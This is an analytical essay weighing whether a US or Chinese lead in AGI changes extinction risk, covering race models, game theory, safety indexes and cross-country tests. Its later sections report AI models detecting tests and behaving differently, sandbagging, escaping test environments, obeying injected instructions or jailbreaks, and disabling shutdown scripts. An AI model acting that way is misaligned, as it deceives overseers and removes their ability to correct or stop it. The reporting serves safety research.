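Politicians who understand technology may be better at telling sound warnings from bad ones. In a 2025 online discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the original poster wrote that if the intelligence of the governing class mattered, China's rulers beat America's "hands down". Somebody replied that intelligence is a good sign only in a ruler who cares about you. This objection is fair if the fear is life under an obedient Chinese superintelligence, but it matters much less for extinction, because the rulers would die too.

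The best-known evidence comes from Hinton, who told the comedian Jon Stewart about meeting a Politburo member in China, an engineer who had done postdoctoral work at Imperial College London. Hinton said the man understood very well that AI would become more intelligent than people and that something would have to stop it from taking over. He said Chinese leaders, many of them engineers, understood such things "much better than a bunch of lawyers". The visit left Hinton more optimistic about the danger from AI itself, though he did not say the same about people misusing it. He also expects China to share any method of making AI not want to take over, because it would not want an AI takeover to start in America either.

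Hinton did not name the official, who was probably Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that Chen met Hinton on 24 July 2025, just before a large AI conference in the city. A host has reason to agree with a famous guest, and one well-informed official is weak evidence about two dozen. American politicians are not all uninformed, either. In the same interview, Hinton said that Senator Bernie Sanders was "getting the idea".

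Shih's account of the leadership partly supports the general claim. Several Politburo members trained in China's best science and engineering programs, and scholars regularly lecture to the whole body. Lecturers told Shih that the questions afterward are unscripted. He thinks Xi is probably better prepared on policy than American leaders because experts talk to him so often. But Shih also doubts that a technical degree makes anyone good at governing. Ding, whose speech about brakes began the argument, studied metallurgical forging. Shih would still rank him in the top quarter of the leadership to run AI.

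Leaders with engineering training also need to hear about the relevant risks. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the Politburo session on AI in April 2025 was only the second of its kind, after one in 2018. The speaker was Zheng Nanning, a professor who, by Qian's account, thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Leaders could easily understand such a talk and still learn nothing about AI that deceives the people who train it, unless the speaker raised the subject. A speaker is less likely to do so in China than in the West because China has so few specialists in loss of control.

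### Bad news inside the system

Censorship can keep an accident from the public, but the information problem that matters most for this argument is that officials can hide dangers from the party. The party cannot use its power to slow or stop AI development in response to a danger it does not know about.

Chernobyl is the usual example of a state that had every reason to want safety, and a way to shut the reactor down, but did not get a warning to the people who needed it. Soviet specialists knew before the 1986 accident that the reactor's control rods, which were supposed to shut it down, could briefly raise its power when they first went in. The operators on duty that night did not know. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded.

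An official whom the party places in an AI company could face similar pressures. The company may be a national champion, and Xi wants to beat the Americans. If the official reports that the newest model seems to be deceiving its testers and is wrong, he has delayed an important project for nothing. If he is right, his superiors may ask why he let things get so far. The safest choice for his career will often be to have a small repair made and send a reassuring memo. American managers also have reasons to play down problems, but their engineers can take those problems outside the company.

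A Chinese engineer can take a warning to the party but not to the public. That may be enough if the warning reaches a senior official who wants to hear it, and Shih thinks many channels carry expertise from lower levels to the top. But the engineer has to choose the right channel and trust that it is open. If a manager blocks the warning, leaking it is likely to bring punishment, which will discourage the engineer's colleagues from doing the same. Xi is also a bottleneck. Shih estimates that Xi and his colleagues spend about 270 days a year in policy meetings, and a warning about one model has to compete with everything else for a place in the briefing book.

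A government will stop a dangerous system only if its leaders learn of it in time and are willing to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese leaders would learn of such a system in time in 40% of cases and would stop it in 80% of those, while American leaders would learn in time in 80% of cases but stop it in only 40% of those. Each government would then stop the system 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8). If fear of losing power made the Chinese leaders certain to act, their figure would rise from 32% to 40%. If officials instead reported bad news more honestly, so that the leaders learned in time in 60% of cases, it would rise from 32% to 48%, even if the leaders were no more willing to act.

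The people able to shut an AI down would also need to know what to look for. Shih says the party is so afraid of subversive content that it will want humans to check an AI's output, even when the AI seems well trained. But those checkers read what reaches the public, and a company would probably use its most capable system internally first. If the system started to work against its makers there, it might never produce a sentence that a censor would object to.

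## The case that the leader matters little

Some of the people most worried about extinction think neither country's strengths would make much difference. One reason is that nobody may know how to align a superintelligence, in which case it would escape control whichever country built it. Another is that the race itself may cause most of the danger by pushing whoever leads to cut safety work. These reasons partly conflict, because the race can add much danger only if alignment had a fair chance of succeeding without it.

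### Alignment may be too hard for anyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost any other organisation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of its technical governance team write that China building superintelligence first would be "similarly bad as the US", because the system would probably be misaligned and would then kill everyone regardless of who built it.

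Barnett and Scher expect human extinction by default if developers build superintelligence soon. Researchers cannot inspect the motives of today's strongest systems and do not know how to do so even in principle. Competition also pushes companies to give AIs long-term goals and less supervision. Solving alignment may take decades. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high both under a US government project and if private companies continue to compete with little regulation. They rate it as low only under an internationally enforced halt.

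They list the claim that the two countries are equivalent in an appendix, among assumptions that readers may reject, and do not argue for it at length. They cite earlier work for the view that alignment is this hard. The best-known statement of that view is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would probably end up with goals its developers did not want, because developers do not write an AI's goals into it. Developers adjust an enormous set of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Similarly, evolution selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. The superintelligence would be able to stop anyone from correcting its goals. Engineers normally learn from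 failures, but they could not learn from this one because it would kill everyone.

This argument does not depend on the developer's nationality. American and Chinese companies train AI by much the same methods, and the leader from either country would be making a first attempt. One company might have a more careful staff, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think care can make up for methods that don't work.

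Some recent evidence fits their view. Rendall and colleagues report, citing OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model and other sources, that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Good test results are then a poor guide to what a system will do later. But Rendall and colleagues do not share the book's certainty. They say none of the bad outcomes is inevitable, and quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

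Even strong evidence that misalignment is common would not show that the risk is the same under a US lead and a Chinese lead. The risk would be the same only if careful developers failed to prevent misalignment about as often as careless ones.

### When safety effort changes the outcome

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy, a 30% chance that it is hard but achievable, and a 30% chance that no present developer can achieve it. Suppose also that an American leader would put more effort into safety than a Chinese one.

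| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Extinction risk, US leader | Extinction risk, Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Hard but achievable | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Out of reach | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| **Overall** | | **33.8%** | **42.8%** |

Total extinction risk is 0.8 + 6 + 27 = 33.8% under a US lead and 0.8 + 15 + 27 = 42.8% under a Chinese lead. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the middle case, which has a 30% probability and in which the two risks differ by 30 points. The leader makes no difference in the other two cases, because extra effort isn't needed if alignment is easy and wouldn't help if it is out of reach.

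A pessimist convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares might put 90% on "out of reach", 8% on the middle case and 2% on "easy", which would give a total extinction risk of about 82.6% under an American leader and 85% under a Chinese one. An optimist who put 90% on "easy", 8% on the middle case and 2% on "out of reach" would get 5.2% and 7.6%. The gap is 2.4 points for both, so they can agree that the leader matters little while disagreeing sharply about how likely AI is to kill everyone. In relative terms, though, a Chinese lead raises the optimist's risk by nearly half and the pessimist's by only about 3%.

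The probability of the middle case depends partly on how long alignment takes. If a leader spent a seven-month lead entirely on alignment, and the remaining alignment work were equally likely to take any length of time up to 20 years, seven months would be enough in only 3% of cases. If the work would take three years at most, it would be enough in 19%.

AI could shorten the wait by doing the research itself. If it worked 30 times as fast as people, it would do more than 17 years of human research in seven months. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher of about human ability and use it to align stronger systems. But OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, after reportedly failing to give it the promised 20% of the company's computing power (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The plan also requires developers to trust the first automated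 researcher, so they would have to solve part of the alignment problem beforehand.

The gap would also shrink if the two countries shared alignment methods, as Hinton expects China to do. Rendall and colleagues point to a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If American alignment methods cut the Chinese risk in the middle case from 50% to 30%, the overall Chinese risk would fall to 36.8%, only three percentage points above the American risk.

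The 90% in the "out of reach" row assumes that both leaders would go ahead. If one were more likely to notice that the problem was unsolved and stop, the leader's identity would matter there too.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and the losers' precautions do not affect the risk.

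A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, and let *s* be the leader's safety level. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

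*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, as does *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which restates the model.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of success. If it holds back, the leader has a 40% chance of success, which the runner-up values half as much as its own, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%.

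| Lead | Risk at enmity 0.25 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

One unit of lead in the model is the delay that complete safety would cause, so a lead in months can be converted to these units. If that delay were 35 months, a seven-month lead would be 0.2 units, and the risk at an enmity of 0.5 would be 60%. If it were 14 months, the same lead would be 0.5 units, and the risk at the same enmity would be zero.

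Nationality therefore affects the risk only if it changes the lead, the enmity or the cost of safety. The model still gives a reason to want a long American lead, because doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk by two thirds, whichever country leads. However, measures that lengthen a lead can also make the other side more hostile. If export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would stay at 60%.

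Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. Suppose Americans had an enmity of 0.8 toward a Chinese winner, the Chinese had an enmity of 0.4 toward an American one, and the lead was 0.2 in either case. The risk would then be 50% under an American lead and 75% under a Chinese lead. The Chinese lead would be more dangerous only because Americans would take greater risks to overturn it.

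The formula also assumes that the runner-up takes only the risks that serve its own interests. A more reckless runner-up can raise the risk even if it never wins. If the runner-up took no precautions, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would have to cut its safety level to about 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk would be 80% instead of 60%.

### More rivals and more information

In most versions of the model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. This matters for the comparison between countries because the leader's closest rival may be a company in the same country, although enmity between the two might be lower.

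Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious may decide for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would make that mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

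Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race riskier. In their model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Public leaderboards could therefore do some harm by showing companies how close their rivals are.

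*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model with the opposite result, in which Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because teams in the older model choose their precautions once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to advance and can adjust their speed over time. Such firms can slow down together, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

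The older model leaves out agreements, inspections and anything the teams might learn during the race. It also assumes that any team willing to accept the delay can achieve complete safety. If Barnett and Scher are right about alignment, no developer can currently achieve complete safety, and a longer lead would help little. The race explains much of the risk only if alignment is hard but achievable.

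### Whether racing is in a country's interest

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. RAND, in *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), traces this thought experiment to its own work in the 1950s. In it, each of two captured criminals does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

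*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival continues, so both countries cut alignment work to the minimum. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. But this definition of security leaves out the country's survival, so it cannot show that racing is rational when racing might kill everyone.

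Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of what advocates of racing believe and ask whether racing would still be worthwhile. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and change it in two steps.

| Payoffs | Neither races | One races: racer / other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 2 each |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 1 each |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 each | 3 / 0 | 1 each |

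The first change, from 2 to 1, reflects the dangers of a race. Advocates of racing argue that researchers need powerful systems to study, so slower AI progress would also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And some precautions, such as laws and treaties, take time no matter how capable the AI is.

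The second change, from 4 to 3, reflects doubts that leading in AI would let a country dominate the others. It might need to be many generations ahead, and a rival could prevent that by stealing the leading model or sabotaging data centers. An intelligence explosion might produce a big enough gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, nobody would have the advantage.

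Even with the final payoffs, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races, and a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country unsure what its rival will do would therefore race. So the argument depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

Suppose the rival races with probability *p* if the country races and with probability *q* if it holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*p* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is less than two thirds of *p*. If restraint cut the chance that China would race from 90% to 40%, holding back would be worth 1.8 and racing 1.2, so the United States should hold back. If restraint cut the chance only to 70%, the United States should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the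 outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold is an illustration. They also leave aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If it would be, the case for restraint is stronger.

### Trust between rivals

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption that makes a race to superintelligence look necessary also makes it more dangerous. The assumption is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, they argue, AI would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop methods of control. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if it escaped.

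Katzke and Futerman describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold depends on the payoff from mutual restraint, and would rise to 50% if that payoff were 3 instead of 10.

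A country might knowingly risk extinction to avoid being dominated by a rival. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a fatal loss of control, and that if it abstains there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If Americans regard Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If they thought Chinese dominance only a third as bad, the 20% chance would be equivalent to a less than 7% risk of losing control, and they would abstain.

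The same game can be a prisoner's dilemma at one level of risk and a trust dilemma at another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always act safely expect 59 points each. A safe player expects 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe player expects 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one, each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. At a 30% risk of disaster, two unsafe players expect only 47.6 each, but neither can gain by becoming safe alone. Above about 51%, two safe players have no reason to change, but an unsafe player facing another gains by becoming safe only when the risk passes 92%.

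*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, as combining the two views in one model. In that model, a country's choice depends on what it gains on the way to AGI, what it thinks the costs are and how soon it expects AGI. Root (2026), also at RAND, concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

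Roussel and colleagues built a model of two countries, each of which can pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. If the countries are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, both race. If they fear it enough, both pause. In between, they may need to trust each other for both to pause, or the leader may pause while the other country races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that case the leader's caution does not remove the risk, whichever country leads.

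Whether a country should race depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues value a safe victory at 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat at 0. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, a race that a country was sure to win would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. That is worse than a safe defeat if *C* is more than about 5.7. A government that thought extinction was ten times as bad as victory was good should therefore prefer a safe defeat to racing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a mutual pause looks limited today, but they think that growing fear of catastrophe is widening it.

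Better safety research might not be enough to end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and the danger grows as the leading system moves further beyond what safety research can handle. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to slow down together. But even if safety research can advance almost as fast as AI, both may race because each expects the other to.

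The published case against racing comes from a fairly small group of people. Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI* and of the papers by Rendall and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues. Two of Roussel's other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that their paper discusses. Agreement among these papers is therefore not independent confirmation. Readers can still check the arguments, and most of the disagreement is about the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

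### Replies from people who favour racing

Many advocates of racing think mutual restraint is not an option. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that takes the opposite view, quotes one of them: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The same person thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce, and Aschenbrenner holds a similar view.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need data centers so large that satellites could see them. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide more evidence. They concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence on less hardware or to spread the training over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. An agreement that relied on counting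 data centers might therefore halt development for several years but not permanently.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, a scenario they consider unrealistic. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Evidence of Chinese companies' interest in AGI has grown since then, which weakens the argument but does not show that China would race even if the United States held back.

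Sarah Kreps offers a different defence of speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Kreps thinks the greatest danger would be a long period in which countries could not tell how close their rivals were to AGI and might miscalculate. In her view, a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that fierce competition leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety, as it already does in the commercial sector. Kreps is writing about stability between states, while Brundage is also worried about accidents and misuse. Both could be right, in which case a faster race would make war less likely and loss of control more likely.

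Supporters of an American lead also reply that the United States should get far enough ahead to have time for caution. Katzke and Futerman, like Bauschard, think that Chinese leaders who expected to lose might attack, perhaps by striking American data centers. Those leaders would be more likely to hold back if they thought they could still win, but that would require a close race, in which the United States would have no time to spare for safety. This dilemma is much weaker if Chinese leaders doubt that superintelligence would be decisive or think an attack would bring nuclear retaliation, because they might then tolerate a long American lead.

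## What developers in each country do about safety

If alignment is hard but achievable, the leader's safety effort could decide whether humanity survives. Supporters of a US lead expect American developers to put more effort into safety than Chinese ones. This can already be partly checked, because companies publish some of their safety work and outsiders can run the same tests on models from both countries.

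### What the companies publish

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who founded an AI safety institute in Beijing. The panel used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Each expert graded against a fixed standard and decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

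Overall scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The table also gives the letter grades in four of the six areas.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US (based in London) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
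| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The risk assessment category covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities and its use of outside testers. The current harms category covers safety benchmarks and past incidents, and the existential safety category covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

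The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the American scores range from 2.66 to 0.65, a spread about twice the gap between the averages. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

The clearest difference between the two countries is in safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what it would do about them. By June 2026, all five American companies had published one, and none of the three Chinese companies had. These frameworks guarantee little, though. The reviewers noted that thresholds are rarely numerical and that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers. xAI's framework doesn't name anyone with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. Four of the five American companies have also weakened earlier pledges to pause.

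Tests for loss of control look for signs that a model could do AI research unaided, deceive its testers or resist correction. The reviewers praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it. Two of them thought OpenAI's testing covered the widest range of risks. xAI published no data on its models' ability to do AI research. Alibaba disclosed more than the other two Chinese companies about its model's tendency to misbehave, but all three got an F for risk assessment.

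Outside testing was weak everywhere. Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that these testers finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. This matters for loss of control because a model that worked against its makers could start doing so before outsiders had finished testing it.

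DeepSeek has since arranged an outside test of its own. For Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance, whatever the outcome. Concordia, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings. Few paid tests are more independent than this one. But the report came out on 26 November. If "0813" in the model's name is its release date, as with a later DeepSeek model, the public had already been using the model for more than three months.

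Companies rarely publish comparable figures on how many people work on alignment, which would be the most direct measure of safety effort. The reviewers credited Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams and found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI. Outside the companies, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in 2024 and identified 11 key research groups. Relatively little of this work tried to interpret what happens inside the models.

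### Poor practice or poor disclosure

The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. To keep this from counting unfairly against Chinese companies, the institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The reviewers still thought that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected the rules the two companies work under.

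The letter grades suggest that differences in disclosure explain much of the gap between American and Chinese companies. On safety frameworks, which are published documents, the American companies average about 1.9 and the Chinese ones about 0.5. On current harms, where outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.4. But that area mostly covers harms to users and misuse, so the similar scores are weak evidence about loss of control.

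Companies also get some credit on the index for cooperating with the institute. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company returned the questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the questionnaire. xAI failed to return it for the first time since the index began.

Chinese companies have done more on safety since June. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In October it reported that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use in cyberattacks and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. None of this would have counted toward the July grades, and the index did not grade Moonshot or ByteDance.

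### Chinese commitments and frameworks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data, be open about their models' abilities and limits, and study the risks of more advanced systems. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such signatures as generic.

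China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes a researcher, Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries. The project itself is more guarded, arguing that the party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that much of what the state means by safety would look unsafe in a freer society. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company can keep a promise about AI *anquan* partly by censoring its model.

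In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more specific document with Concordia AI, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", beyond which developers should suspend development or deployment. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI that deceives its overseers and AI that copies itself without permission. This is the closest Chinese equivalent to the American companies' frameworks, but no other developer has to follow it. It may still influence binding rules, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

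The national framework comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which followed versions in 2024 and 2025, sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times.

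A TC260 document describes some of the behaviour that worries Western researchers. Its examples include models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction might go beyond what people can foresee and control. Chinese officials who deal with AI safety therefore have access to a reasonable description of the problem, though the same document calls promoting innovation the first priority.

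The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 of the framework was not binding, but thought it could show which technical standards, and possibly regulations, were coming. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator did not hurry to issue more binding law and instead kept its influence through yearly updates of the framework.

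Chinese companies face some binding rules. Since 2023, they have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though the assessment mostly covers forbidden content. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a May 2026 policy in which China tells developers of AI agents to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China was also drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety.

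These documents do not make clear how much weight Chinese institutions give to loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, says in the Reuters article carried by The Standard that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. A company that shares the think tank's ranking would have little reason to spend much on preventing loss of control now.

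### The same tests on models from both countries

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test fed AI agents malicious instructions while they worked on a user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as agents built on leading American models, and in a simulation some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords. Another test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's refusals. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

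Both tests measure misuse rather than whether a model has goals of its own. The hijacking result is still slightly relevant to oversight, because developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and a monitor that follows any instruction it reads would be unreliable.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so it had some interest in an unflattering result for DeepSeek. But Concordia, which has no such interest, found something similar when it began to monitor models from 15 developers in 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 40% of the models scored above 80 on its tests of safeguards and 20% scored below 60. Only the models of two American companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, scored above 80 on every test. Google's models did not do so consistently.

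Later Chinese models have done better on some of these measures. CAISI judged in 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. However, it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and would help develop cyberattacks. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however strong they are.

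UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon after its July release, as described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. It scored 32.2% on a benchmark of software exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, so the scores show that Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking but do not show how well the American safeguards would have worked on the same tasks.

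Tests of whether a model would act against its operators bear more directly on extinction risk, and on these the two countries look more alike. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When it was also told to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Because one instruction nearly stopped the behavior, the result suggests that the model was mainly trying to finish its task, as Fangcun also thought. American models have behaved similarly. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script even when told to allow the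 shutdown.

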